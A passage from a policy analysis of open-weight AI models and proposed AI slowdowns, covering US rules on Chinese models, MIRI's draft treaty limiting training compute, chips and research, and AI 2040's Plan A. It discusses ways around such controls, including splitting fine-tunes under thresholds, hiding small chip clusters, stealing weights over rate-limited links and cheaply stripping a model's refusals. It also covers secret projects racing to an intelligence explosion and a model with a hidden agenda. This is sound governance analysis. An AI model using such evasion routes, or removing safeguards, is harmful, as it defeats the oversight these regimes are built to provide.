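The Biden administration followed that principle in its last days, in January 2025, when it issued the first American export controls on model weights. The rule, the AI Diffusion Framework, covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and exempted every model with published weights. It also exempted closed models less capable than the best open one, since restricting them would achieve little when anyone could download a better model. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start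 complying with most of the framework, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it.

The exemption is therefore no longer in force, but it shows how the government then thought about open models. As open models improved, the rule would have covered fewer closed ones. It would not have applied to K3 in any case, because Moonshot trained and published K3 in China, and American export rules don't govern files coming into the United States.

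### Two statements from the industry

On 24 July, before there was a formal proposal, American companies, including NVIDIA, published the letter on open weights that also argued for defenders' access to them. More than 200 organisations have now signed it. The signatories ask the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", to treat distillation as a normal technique unless someone uses it unlawfully, and to help start-ups and researchers get computing power.

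The list includes OpenAI and Google, whose best models are closed and would gain customers from a ban on Chinese ones. It also includes Amazon and Microsoft, which host Chinese models, and DoorDash, which uses them. The letter is not binding, and apart from its point about defenders, it barely addresses the hard case, in which a developer can't recall an open model that has a dangerous ability.

Anthropic did not sign, but its chief executive, Dario Amodei, published a separate statement, which SiliconANGLE covered on 28 July. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had never advocated banning open-weight models and called those without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wanted the government to control exports of powerful chips, stop industrial-scale distillation, and require safety tests for every sufficiently powerful model, open or closed.

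Amodei's three proposals would affect different people. Chip controls affect Chinese developers before they train a model, which is the only stage at which American policy can prevent a release. Limits on distillation would mostly bind Anthropic's own customers and people who pose as customers using fake accounts. Mandatory tests could bind American developers and hosts. If K3 failed an American test, Amazon could be barred from selling access to it, but Moonshot could still publish it from Beijing. None of the three proposals would affect copies that people already have. Anthropic also has a commercial interest in the proposals, since each would hinder its cheapest competitors.

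The White House did not adopt any of these as a rule for open models. Its comments in July suggested that it wanted to preserve open development while taking a hard line on China, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026). Soon afterwards it released an AI framework that, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), relies on developers' voluntary cooperation and leaves out open models. Even if the framework had covered open models, Moonshot and Alibaba would have been unlikely to cooperate.

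### The DeepSeek order

The government did restrict its own agencies. On 24 July, the date of the industry letter, the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to stop buying DeepSeek's products and remove the ones they had. It did not publish the order until 20 October. Bot Mutiny's *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026) reports that the order also covers third-party products built on DeepSeek's models, and that an agency may ask for an exception within 60 days if it can show, for example, that removal would hamper essential work.

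The order excludes the agencies' national security systems, though a December 2025 law already addressed DeepSeek in some of those. The order applies to only one company, so an agency could replace DeepSeek with Qwen or Kimi. Udinmwen (2026) points out in *DHS orders federal agencies to eliminate DeepSeek from their systems* that the order doesn't affect private computers or personal use.

Most of the order's reasons concern DeepSeek's own app and website. The department worries that the company collects personal data, stores it on servers in China and must give Chinese intelligence access to its systems. These are good reasons to keep civil servants off the app, but they don't apply to weights running on an American server with no connection to DeepSeek. The only stated risk that still applies there is that the models themselves may contain malware or other weaknesses.

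The clause on third-party products is the most ambitious part and probably the hardest to carry out. An agency can search its purchase records for DeepSeek's name, but it can't easily find out whether a contractor's document tool runs on an altered DeepSeek model under another name. Buyers of Composer 2 had the same difficulty finding out that it was built on a Moonshot model.

### What the House chairs want

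The House chairs, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, would extend this approach to all Chinese models. They make 12 recommendations, the main ones listed in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026). They would bar Chinese-developed models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure such as power and water. They also want an "AI bill of materials" that lists the models inside a product, and a standard for recording where each model came from.

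The report binds nobody until Congress or the administration acts on it. If they did, the bans would apply to agencies, contractors and infrastructure operators. Airbnb could keep using Qwen to answer its guests, and a company in Jakarta would be unaffected. The bill of materials would be useful because a government that wanted to restrict Chinese models would not currently know where most of them are, but it would depend on companies filling in the form honestly.

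The chairs compare Chinese models to the telecoms equipment of Huawei and ZTE, which Congress eventually paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. The comparison is fair about dependence, since companies use Qwen for the same reasons small carriers bought the equipment: it was cheap and it worked. But it is misleading about removal. Replacing a radio on a tower takes a crew and a new radio, whereas DoorDash thinks it can switch off most of its Chinese models almost at once. Removing a model is also less permanent, because a company can download it again the next day.

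Their first recommendation is to build a strong American open-weight alternative. In the latest independent ranking they reviewed, the best American open model came tenth, behind six Chinese ones. In September, Congress advanced a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones, according to The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026).

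This might well reduce dependence on China, but it is hard to reconcile with a slowdown. No government can recall the weights of a capable American model once it has been published to compete with Qwen, and those weights would also give Chinese laboratories a better base for their own fine-tuning. A country that may want to freeze AI at some level has good reason to hesitate before publishing models close to that level.

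### Would customers leave American companies during a slowdown?

If the United States halted the training of stronger models and China did not, OpenAI and Anthropic could still sell their products, but the products would stop improving. Their customers could move to Chinese models, and the lost revenue would give the companies, their investors and the cities that depend on them a reason to lobby against the halt.

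Some customers have already switched to Chinese models. AFP reported in July that many companies preferred them to stronger but more expensive American ones, according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *Trump under Pressure from All Sides over Chinese AI Surge* (2026). In January 2026, Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had the same score on Artificial Analysis's index. Luong puts Kimi K2.5's price at $1.20 per million tokens and GPT-5.2's at $4.81, averaged over input and output. Mark Montgomery, a security specialist at the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, told Smalley that companies will always overlook security for a lower initial cost.

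The weights of these models are free, but customers still have to pay for the chips to run them. DeepSeek V4 Pro cost $3.96 per million output tokens in the autumn, against $20 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, but V4 Pro was well behind the frontier. K3, which came much closer to the frontier, cost $15, so customers who want the best open model available save about a quarter.

American companies could also cut prices. They spend heavily on training the next model, and a halt would remove that expense. A company that only had to cover the cost of running Opus 5.5 might be able to match K3's price and keep most of its customers for a while, as long as its model was still better.

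Open models would probably catch up six months to a year into the halt. After that, customers who switched would get a better model as well as a cheaper one, so price cuts would no longer be enough to keep them. Switching would also be easy, judging by DoorDash's estimate that it could replace most of its models almost immediately. Commercial pressure to end the halt would therefore become severe at about the time its security benefit ran out.

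#### Are there enough chips?

A shortage of chips could slow this exodus. Moonshot's own shortage after the K3 launch mattered little once other companies could serve the model.

The world's total supply of chips is a firmer limit. By the estimates above, serving K3 to 100 million people a day would take about 450,000 H100s, even if they only chatted with it. That would be 15% of the three million H100-equivalents that AI 2027 gave the whole of China for mid-2026. Agents would need far more. Chinese companies also want their chips for training, and they have been buying fewer of them. Luong cites an estimate that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google invested at least $350 billion in 2025, compared with less than $40 billion for China's major cloud companies. (Another estimate put China's total at $98 billion.)

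China therefore could not quickly take over the world's AI customers using its own machines. Most customers who switched to a Chinese model would have to run it on chips that American companies own.

American laboratories use a large part of their computing power for research and training, so a halt would leave many of those chips idle. The laboratories, or the companies that lease them the chips, would want to rent out the idle capacity, and hosts of Chinese models would be obvious customers. A halt that only banned training would therefore make K3 cheaper to run. Chip scarcity would protect American laboratories only if the government also kept the idle chips switched off or controlled what ran on them.

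American companies own so much of the computing capacity that Washington could reduce this commercial problem by forbidding American clouds to run Chinese models during the halt. Most large American customers would comply, and many foreign ones would struggle to find enough chips elsewhere. The ban would be less effective against misuse, because a gang with 24 chips of its own would keep running the models.

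A halt combined with a hosting ban would be very unpopular. American businesses would lose access to cheap Chinese models and have to pay for American ones that no longer improved, while competitors abroad used better ones. According to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026), the joint inquiry set out to examine whether American companies had to choose between expensive American models and cheap Chinese ones. Axios noted in July that even an ordinary ban could lock in the dominance of OpenAI and Anthropic, and more than 200 organisations had signed a letter against restrictions within months of the idea becoming public. The government might get companies to accept a halt and hosting ban for a few months, but several years seems unlikely unless China slowed down as well.

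China might also stop giving away its new models. The House report says that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. Chinese developers are selling at a loss with state support, and they would have less reason to do so if their American competitors stopped improving their models. Customers could then keep the old weights but would have to pay for new models, as they now pay OpenAI and Anthropic.

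## The MIRI draft agreement: limits on training, chips and research

An American halt would probably not last through several years of Chinese progress, so a long slowdown needs China to stop as well. In November 2025, MIRI's technical governance team published a complete draft agreement for this, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025). It has fifteen articles, with notes on the reasons for each. The team wants to postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until people know how to build it safely. They admit that the political will for this does not yet exist.

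Scher and colleagues expect little from an American pause alone, which might last six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up. A deal between the United States and China that nobody enforced elsewhere would also fail as others caught up, probably within a couple of years. They therefore start with those two countries and then try to include or contain everyone else.

An Executive Council, initially just those two countries, makes the main decisions by consensus. A Coalition Technical Body keeps the registers, reviews training runs and updates the limits, and either country can veto its actions. Its director-general can change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Council approves it.

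### The limits on training

Scher and colleagues limit the number of operations used to train a model because nobody can reliably predict its abilities before training. They would prefer to limit the abilities directly.

| Limit | Value in the draft | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monitored Threshold | 10²² FLOP | larger runs need a report in advance, techniques from an approved list, and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
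| Strict Post-training Threshold | 10²³ FLOP | nobody may exceed this in a run that further trains an existing model |
| Strict Threshold | 10²⁴ FLOP | nobody may exceed this in any training run |
| Covered chip cluster | more than 16 H100-equivalents | the owner must keep the chips in a declared, monitored facility |

The Technical Body can make exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), from May, repeats these numbers unchanged.

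The ceiling of 10²⁴ is severe. DeepSeek-V3 took three times as much training compute, Kimi K2.5 nearly six times by Epoch's estimate, and GPT-4 twenty times. Scher and colleagues set it below what good models from August 2025 used, to leave a margin for better algorithms.

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning both count as training. Any further training of a model that existed before the agreement falls under the lower limit of 10²³ FLOP, which is the main way the draft restricts published weights. Cursor's Composer 2.5 used about 3.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP of further training, more than 300 times that limit.

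Someone who removed a model's refusals, by contrast, would not even have to file a report. The House chairs cited a cost of $4,400 for doing this to GLM-5.3. At the chip price and speed assumed for Composer 2.5, that buys about 3 × 10²¹ FLOP, a third of the Monitored Threshold.

The allowance below 10²² FLOP also permits training on a lot of text. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter for each token, so someone could train Kimi K3, which has 104 billion active parameters, on about 16 billion tokens without telling anyone. That is about 50 times as much text as O'Brien and colleagues used to try to teach their filtered models biology.

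The limits apply to each run, and the articles contain no rule for adding up successive runs on the same model. A developer could therefore stay under the limits by splitting a large fine-tune into many small ones. Negotiators could easily add such a rule, but inspectors would then need to know a model's whole training history.

It is harder to say whether the limits would prevent another jump like the one from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3, because Z.ai has not published how much computation that jump took. Even a run under the 10²³ limit would need the consent of both countries' inspectors once it passed 10²².

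### Models that are already public

By mid-2025, developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP. In their notes on the training limits, Scher and colleagues write that many of these models have published weights and that "it is not feasible to prevent people from using them". They think it is feasible to stop large modifications. The agreement would not require anyone to delete a model.

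It also has no specific rule against publishing weights. A new model would have to be small enough to train legally, and inspectors could demand changes before approving a run above 10²² FLOP. But the draft includes no instruction for them to consider whether the developer will publish the weights. The appendix on preparatory steps suggests that the United States work with China on standards for open weights, particularly to address risks such as biological weapons.

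The larger gap is that the agreement doesn't explicitly ban publishing closed models that already exist when it begins. If Anthropic published the weights of Claude Fable 5.2 during the halt, that would involve no training. A government might invoke the general ban on activities that "materially advance toward ASI" (artificial superintelligence), but the company could dispute whether publication does that. One such release, or a theft, would immediately reduce L in the lag formula to zero. A freeze lasting decades would need an explicit rule against publishing these models, and good security for as long as they exist.

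Scher and colleagues concentrate on training because it is much easier to detect than misuse of a finished model. They warn that if existing models could already cause a catastrophe or do much of the work of AI research, governments would have to control inference too, with more intrusive measures. In August 2025 they thought existing models did not obviously pose that problem. By late 2026 GLM-5.3 can build working exploits, and an early version of K3 did most of its own team's kernel optimisation. These abilities make the case for leaving inference uncontrolled much weaker, though neither amounts to a catastrophe or a takeoff.

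### What sixteen chips can run

A covered cluster is a set of AI chips with a combined computing capacity of more than 16 H100-equivalents. Chips count as a set if they share a site, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits a second, or work together on one job. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few individuals would exceed the limit.

The limit is also meant to make illegal training slow. On Scher and colleagues' rather optimistic assumptions about chip performance, 16 H100s would take 7.3 days to reach 10²² FLOP, 73 days to reach 10²³ (the limit for further training of published models) and two years to reach 10²⁴. An unmonitored cluster is therefore poorly suited to training a new model, but it could be used to improve an existing one that fits in its memory.

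For people who only want to run published models, the hosting estimates for a one-trillion-parameter model and for K3 compare with the limit as follows.

| Use of published weights | H100-equivalents | Under the draft |
|---|---|---|
| Trillion-parameter model on one server | 8 | unrestricted |
| The same model on two servers | 16 | unrestricted, exactly at the limit |
| Kimi K3 on three H100 servers | 24 | legal in a monitored facility |
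| 1,000 agents using a trillion-parameter model | 200 | legal in a monitored facility |
| 10,000 agents using Kimi K3 | 6,500 | legal in a monitored facility |

Running K3 on H100s takes at least three eight-chip servers in practice, and the draft gives three such servers in one building as an example of a covered cluster. The owner could keep running K3 but would have to register the chips and, in most cases, move them to a larger data centre and use them remotely. Amazon could still sell access to GLM-5.3, and Airbnb could still use Qwen to answer its guests. The inspectors' job would be to make sure nobody trained models on the chips, not to read customers' queries. For example, they could limit the speed of the connections between chips, since training needs much faster connections than running a model does.

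Under the draft, a criminal gang could legally own one server but would have to hide three, which might not be difficult. Scher and colleagues think governments can probably find clusters of 10,000 chips easily, are unsure about clusters of 1,000, and expect serious difficulty below 100. The draft gives countries 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the timetable in its appendix allows two years for clusters of 16 to 100 chips.

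Another weakness is that an H100-equivalent measures speed, whereas hosting a large model depends first on memory. Nvidia's H20 chip, designed for the Chinese market, has 96 gigabytes of memory but only about 15% of an H100's speed. Twenty-four H20s could hold K3 comfortably and would count as fewer than four H100-equivalents. Scher and colleagues suggest that the limit may have to fall to 8, but this would still exempt the H20s and a single H100 server. A limit on hosting would have to count memory as well.

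The draft's inspection rules are much stronger for large sites. Countries must update their registers every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. A country that suspects a hidden site in another can request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country must let inspectors in within 24 hours. Each country has to accept up to 20 of these inspections a year. But the Executive Council must approve each one by consensus, so the United States and China could each veto an inspection on their own soil. A veto would look very suspicious, but the other country would then have to rely on its own satellites and spies, which the draft forbids countries to obstruct.

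### How fast the ceiling wears out

A compute ceiling limits ability only while the same ability keeps requiring the same amount of compute. If better methods divide the requirement by g each year, a model that takes C operations today will fit under the ceiling of 10²⁴ after

years = ln(C / 10²⁴) / ln g

Scher and colleagues took g = 3 from an earlier study led by Anson Ho. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) later put scores from many tests on one scale in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* and estimated g at about 6.

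| Compute needed at the start | Years to reach 10²⁴ at threefold | At sixfold |
|---|---|---|
| 5.8 × 10²⁴ (Kimi K2.5) | 1.6 | 1.0 |
| 10²⁵ | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| 10²⁶ | 4.2 | 2.6 |
| 3 × 10²⁶ | 5.2 | 3.2 |

K2.5 was available by January 2026. At the sixfold rate, a developer could train an equally capable model within the ceiling by early 2027, probably before any such treaty exists. This is concerning, given what Cursor later built from K2.5.

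In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that advanced the frontier, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. He attributes most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), some of the models used far less, and Anthropic now recommends that regulation of large developers begin at 10²⁵ FLOP.

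The day after Kaplan's post, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called it "really bad news" for international agreements that rely on checking compute. Vladimir Nesov replied that the strongest models could still have used more compute, given the word "most". He guessed that Claude Fable 5 took about 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, and that the methods of late 2026 could reproduce it with 10²⁶.

The disclosure weakens the case for thresholds of 10²⁶ FLOP, which would have missed most of these models, more than the case for MIRI's, which is a hundred times lower. But it also shortens the time MIRI's ceiling was supposed to provide. At the sixfold rate, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train at the end of 2026 would take 10²⁴, MIRI's ceiling, by the middle of 2029.

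That date could be too early. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. A method that saves a lot of compute at 10²⁶ FLOP may save little at 10²⁴, so developers confined to small runs would not get the full benefit of past progress. They would also have trouble discovering methods that only work at a larger scale.

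It could also be too late, because AI now helps with the research. AP (2026) reported in November that Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as fast as a year earlier. The figure comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR had unusually good access to the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and researchers at both were very unsure how to interpret it. If efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the 2.6 years would shrink to 1.3.

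The Technical Body could lower the ceiling each year to keep up. It would then have to lower the cluster limit too, or people could train forbidden models on unmonitored chips. With threefold progress a year, about five H100s would match today's 16 after one year, and about one would after two and a half years. With sixfold progress, about one would be enough after a year and a half. An H100 has three to ten times the capacity of most consumer PCs, according to MIRI's summary, so at the sixfold rate the inspectors would have to monitor ordinary PCs within two to three years.

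### Why the draft restricts research too

Scher and colleagues consider monitoring home computers both impractical and wrong. Their alternative is to stop the research that would make such monitoring necessary.

They also worry about sudden jumps in efficiency. The earlier study led by Ho found that the transformer, the network design behind modern language models, cut the computation needed for a given ability by a factor of 7.2, equivalent to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another such invention could make the limits obsolete before the Technical Body had time to react. A completely different approach to AI might need few specialised chips.

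Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, relates a similar worry from Anthropic about limits on pretraining, a model's first round of training. Laboratories would rely more on reinforcement learning, and they could use the wait to find better training methods. MIRI's limits include reinforcement learning, so they deal with the first problem, but only limits on research could deal with the second.

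The draft therefore restricts research on better training methods for general-purpose AI, on training across scattered sites that inspectors would miss, and on designing or manufacturing better AI chips. The Technical Body would classify such research as either controlled, which governments must monitor, or banned. Countries could not fund, publish, teach or host banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery or medical diagnosis, would remain unrestricted as long as it did not make AI more capable in general.

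The research ban would end much of what open-weight developers do besides publishing weights. The 2.5-fold efficiency gain that Moonshot reports for K3 amounts to about half a year of progress at the sixfold annual rate. Publishing a technical report on the next such improvement would probably be illegal. The ban would come too late to keep K3's architecture secret, since anyone who has the weights can examine it, but the weights don't include the full training recipe.

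#### Could anyone enforce it?

Research is harder for a government to monitor than chips, which it can count, because a new algorithm may fit on a page. In the August 2025 talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher acknowledged how hard it would be to tell harmless AI work from dangerous work.

Scher and colleagues argue that governments could monitor dangerous AI research because few people can do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The Kimi K2 paper lists only 168 authors. Governments could interview such researchers, track where they work, place auditors in high-risk organisations, and offer asylum to whistleblowers. Most researchers want to obey the law and keep their jobs, so cutting off funding and publication would discourage many of them without any surveillance.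 Scher and colleagues concede that a few people exploring a new approach on ordinary hardware might escape notice.

This is convincing for companies like OpenAI and Moonshot, whose research needs large teams and thousands of chips, but less so for people who modify open models. Hugging Face had 8 million users in April 2025, and although most of them will never discover anything important, nobody could interview them all. The estimate also includes only human researchers. A small team can have a capable published model do some of its research, on a server smaller than those inspectors monitor.

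#### What would happen to open science?

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "controversial and normally a bad idea", but argue it is necessary because AI could still advance through better algorithms if only compute were limited. They hope the restrictions could stay narrow enough to do negligible damage outside AI.

The MIRI paper cites precedents for restricting research. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret by default, even when a private person discovered it. In 1975, at Asilomar in California, biologists agreed among themselves not to do certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. Until 1996, the American government used arms export rules to restrict cryptography.

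Nuclear weapons research, however, began largely in secret government projects, while the basic methods of modern AI have been in public papers for years. The draft could slow new discoveries but could not make the existing literature secret. Even the nuclear rule's legality is uncertain in the United States. In 1979 the government tried to stop the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about the hydrogen bomb, then dropped the case before the Supreme Court could decide whether the rule violated free speech. A ban on publishing an algorithm would almost certainly be challenged in court.

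A state able to track researchers and inspect data centres could misuse those powers. Scher and colleagues accept this risk but consider the alternative worse, because if a private company built an obedient superintelligence, one to ten people might control it. This comparison depends on how soon one expects superintelligence, since someone who thinks it is decades away would be accepting surveillance now to prevent a distant danger.

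### Countries that stay out

Member countries could buy AI chips from one another, and these sales would normally be approved. Non-members would normally be refused both AI chips and the machines for making them. They would also need the Technical Body's permission to buy other advanced chips, defined as those made with a 28-nanometre or newer process. They could still rent monitored chips in member countries, though the draft's notes allow for cutting off both that access and access to AI services.

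The supply chain makes this threat credible. TSMC, in Taiwan, manufactures about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. China's own chip industry is the main exception, but China would be a party to the agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that Taiwan could accept inspections without signing, as it already does under the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

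A country that stayed out of the agreement would keep the models it had already downloaded. But AI chips typically last only a few years, so without replacements it would gradually lose the ability to run large models within its borders. Ordinary computers could still run small models.

If a country or company nonetheless tried to build superintelligence, members could impose sanctions, restrict its assets, refuse visas and appeal to the UN Security Council. As a last resort, they could sabotage its computers, seize its chips or bomb its data centres. Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft, compares the arrangement to a defensive military coalition of former rivals.

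The grounds for such measures are broad, because the draft counts any unauthorised AI development that exceeds the training limits as an attempt to build superintelligence. Using 1,000 rented H100s, a company outside the agreement could pass the limit for further training in 28 hours, at a cost of about $56,000, even if it were only adapting Kimi K3 to write better software in Portuguese. The draft requires any response to be necessary and proportionate, so an air strike would be hard to justify in that case, but sanctions would not be.

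A member that wanted to leave would have to give 12 months' notice and either surrender its covered chips and chip-making equipment or destroy them under supervision. Scher and colleagues know that such rules can fail. North Korea left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, tested a nuclear weapon in 2006 and endured the sanctions that followed. A government that broke out of MIRI's agreement with its data centres intact would have an easier start, because it could begin with the best published model and use all its computing power to improve it.

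## AI 2040's Plan A: a US–China deal that bans new advanced open weights

The AI 2027 team's "Plan A" would let AI keep improving, slowly and in public view, whereas MIRI's draft would hold it near its present level for decades. Unlike the slowdown ending, Plan A includes a rule on open weights. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, which went online on 9 July 2026 according to Timewell (2026), presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. In its scenario, the United States and China make a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

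The authors give something like Plan A a 5–20% chance of happening. Kokotajlo said in an interview that even if it did happen, he sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026). He defends the plan by arguing that every alternative is worse.

The story is also deliberately biased, in that America makes only good decisions while everyone else behaves realistically. AI 2040 therefore had to give reasons for Beijing to agree, but could assume that Washington would.

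### Four principles

Kokotajlo summarises the plan in four principles. The first is to buy time by keeping AI progress to a regular yearly pace and preventing an intelligence explosion. The second is total research transparency, with companies publishing almost everything about how they train their models, but not their customers' conversations. The third is to spread AI widely, so that no company or government has a monopoly. He expects slow progress and open research to achieve this largely by themselves, since other companies and countries would catch up.

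The fourth principle is reversibility. The world would keep making chips during a slowdown, so if the deal collapsed, a new race might start with ten or a hundred times as much computing power and go even faster. AI 2040 calls for a way to destroy the extra chips before a new race could begin.

| Time in the story | What happens |
|---|---|
| 2029 | the two countries agree, and the training of new models stops for about six months |
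| 2030 | the monitoring equipment is ready |
| Early 2030s | both countries raise a shared ceiling on AI ability, at the same rate |
| Mid-2030s | they pause at AIs that match the best human experts in every field |
| 2040 | governments hand some powers to AIs they judge safe, and superintelligence follows |

Each country would regulate its own companies and check what the others were doing. Kokotajlo now thinks the United States should regulate at home first and then invite China to do the same, partly because he believes Chinese progress follows American progress.

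### Finding the chips

Scott Alexander, who helped with Plan A's text but is not a listed author this time, describes the monitoring in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026). The few companies and factories that design and make AI chips would have to send new ones only to licensed customers, and inspectors would check that they did. Investigators would trace existing chips through the sales records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The chips' owners would then move nearly all of them to licensed data centres that the other country could inspect. The monitoring devices would take one or two years to develop. Kokotajlo puts their initial cost in the single-digit billions of dollars and expects them to add 0.1–1% to the cost of each new data centre.

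AI 2040 estimates that this would locate 98.5% of existing chips. It assumes that China hides the rest and uses them for a secret project, which by its calculation would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion. One author explained the slow pace under the AI Futures Project's announcement on LessWrong. The secret project would have about 500,000 H100-equivalents, while the world would have about 200 million at the start of 2029, half of them doing AI research. That would give the secret project about 1/200 of the computing power that the open projects had been using for research.

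Smuggling estimates suggest that 500,000 chips is a plausible assumption but not a cautious one. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Sales records are least reliable for smuggled chips, because smugglers falsify the records or avoid creating them. Many of these chips will have worn out by the early 2030s, but more have probably arrived since 2025. At the top of Epoch's range, a secret project could have three times the assumed 500,000 chips.

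MIRI's inspectors would look for clusters as small as 17 chips. Plan A can tolerate far more hidden hardware because it aims to finish the work on AI safety within about a decade, before a secret project could catch up.

### Data centres as hostages

In the story, China builds its new data centres in Canada, and the United States builds its own in Mongolia. If the deal collapses, American and Canadian forces would move to seize the Chinese sites, and China would destroy its chips rather than lose them. The reverse would happen in Mongolia. AI 2040 calls this "mutually assured compute destruction", after the nuclear doctrine.

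In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that such sites would be valuable hostages. A country that feared losing them might strike first or destroy them during a false alarm. Nuclear deterrence is more stable because each side has weapons that would survive an attack.

In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, the blogger 1a3orn also argues that an AI takeoff would be harder to detect than a missile launch. Radar can detect missiles, but a panel of experts would have to judge whether a takeoff had begun, and they would disagree. 1a3orn adds that a government might trigger the destruction for unrelated reasons. For example, if China's economy came to depend less on AI chips than America's, Beijing could gain by destroying everyone's chips.

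The threat to blow up data centres may work as a deterrent, but carrying it out would destroy only hardware, not the copies of a model that people have already downloaded. AI 2040 acknowledges that new training methods are just as hard to take back. It therefore proposes that AI improve mainly through more chips, with as few new methods as possible, and that the weights of the best models stay in the data centres.

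### Which weights the plan would ban

AI 2040 recommends against "publicly releasing frontier model weights" for two main reasons. A secret project could use published weights to attempt an intelligence explosion. Criminals could also remove a model's refusals and have it design biological weapons such as mirror life. The plan includes defences against such weapons but strongly favours preventing attacks, because biological attack is much easier than defence.

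The ban covers only "frontier" models, so a company could presumably still publish a weak model. It could perhaps also publish an old model once better ones existed, in which case the rule would only delay publication. But the reasons for the ban concern what a model can do, and a model able to automate AI research would be just as useful to a secret project after better models had appeared. A workable rule would therefore need to name an ability that no published model may have.

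The ban would presumably start with the deal, in 2029, when Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 and more than two years of successors would already be public. That may be too late. Kokotajlo's median estimate is that AI will fully automate AI research by the end of 2028. Open developers who trail by half a year and work at an ordinary pace would reach the same level in mid-2029. If negotiations ran a few months late, the weights the plan is most meant to keep secret could be public before anyone signed.

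People could keep the models they had already downloaded, since the recommendation concerns new releases. Anyone with only a few chips could run a model without approval. The licensed data centres that serve customers would run only approved models, so Amazon could keep hosting GLM-5.3 only if regulators approved it.

One commenter under the announcement worried that if companies had to publish every new technique, people could use the techniques to make existing open-weight models dangerously capable. Cursor's Composer 2.5 shows that further training can substantially improve an old model. Plan A would make training on that scale difficult, because few people outside the monitored sites would have ten thousand chips, but it could not stop improvements that need little compute.

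### Publishing the method and keeping the model

Plan A calls for publishing the code used to train new advanced models but bans publishing their weights. Séb Krier, who works for an AI company, objected that the plan was presented as close to mandatory open source while calling for a ban on open weights. *Our response to Séb Krier on Plan A* answers that the two kinds of openness help different people. Training code helps the public check whether a company has built a hidden agenda into its AI, which weights don't because no one can yet read them. Published weights are more useful to criminals, because removing a finished model's refusals takes far less computing power than training a model from the published code.

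Cost estimates support the second point. The House chairs cited an estimate of $4,400 for removing most of GLM-5.3's refusals. Training Kimi K2.5, a weaker model, from scratch would cost about $8 million at the chip price and speed assumed for Composer 2.5, which is 1,800 times as much. Even though anyone could read the method, hardly anyone outside the monitored data centres could afford to use it on a frontier model.

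The plan has two kinds of data centre. Research centres may train new models. Their code and experiment records are public, while the weights and much of the training data stay in a closed database. Service centres run approved models for customers and send out only the answers. Outsiders can rent chips in the research centres to experiment on the newest models, which would give academics some of what they now get from open weights.

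Plan A would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second to stop anyone from smuggling out the weights. Alexander writes that stealing a model over such a connection would take decades, but a thief with the whole connection could steal a model the size of K3, at 1.4 terabytes, in 16 days. The theft would take 20 years only if the file were about 600 terabytes. The speed limit protects the weights less than two other obstacles do. Thieves would have to share the connection with everyone else, and they would have to disguise what they sent because a public database would record it.

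The claim about checking for hidden agendas is weaker than it first appeared. In the comments on the authors' response, one researcher said they would rather have the weights than the data and code to inspect a current model, because more existing techniques work on weights. One of the authors admitted that the original passage was somewhat misleading, since most of the training data would be in the closed database and only AIs could examine it fully. The case for the ban therefore depends mainly on misuse and secret projects.

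### An algorithm that needs few chips

Another commenter under the announcement thought that open research could defeat the plan, because researchers might discover a learning method efficient enough to produce a superhuman AI on modest hardware, and would then have to publish it. The commenter wanted secrecy laws like those that cover military radar, security clearances for researchers, and a constant presence of Chinese officials in American laboratories.

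Kokotajlo was open to this if the political will appeared, but he thought that restricting what researchers may tell each other would make it harder for the public to judge whether an AI was safe. Another participant pointed out that secrecy would leave both governments with the dangerous method, which each could run without the other's knowledge.

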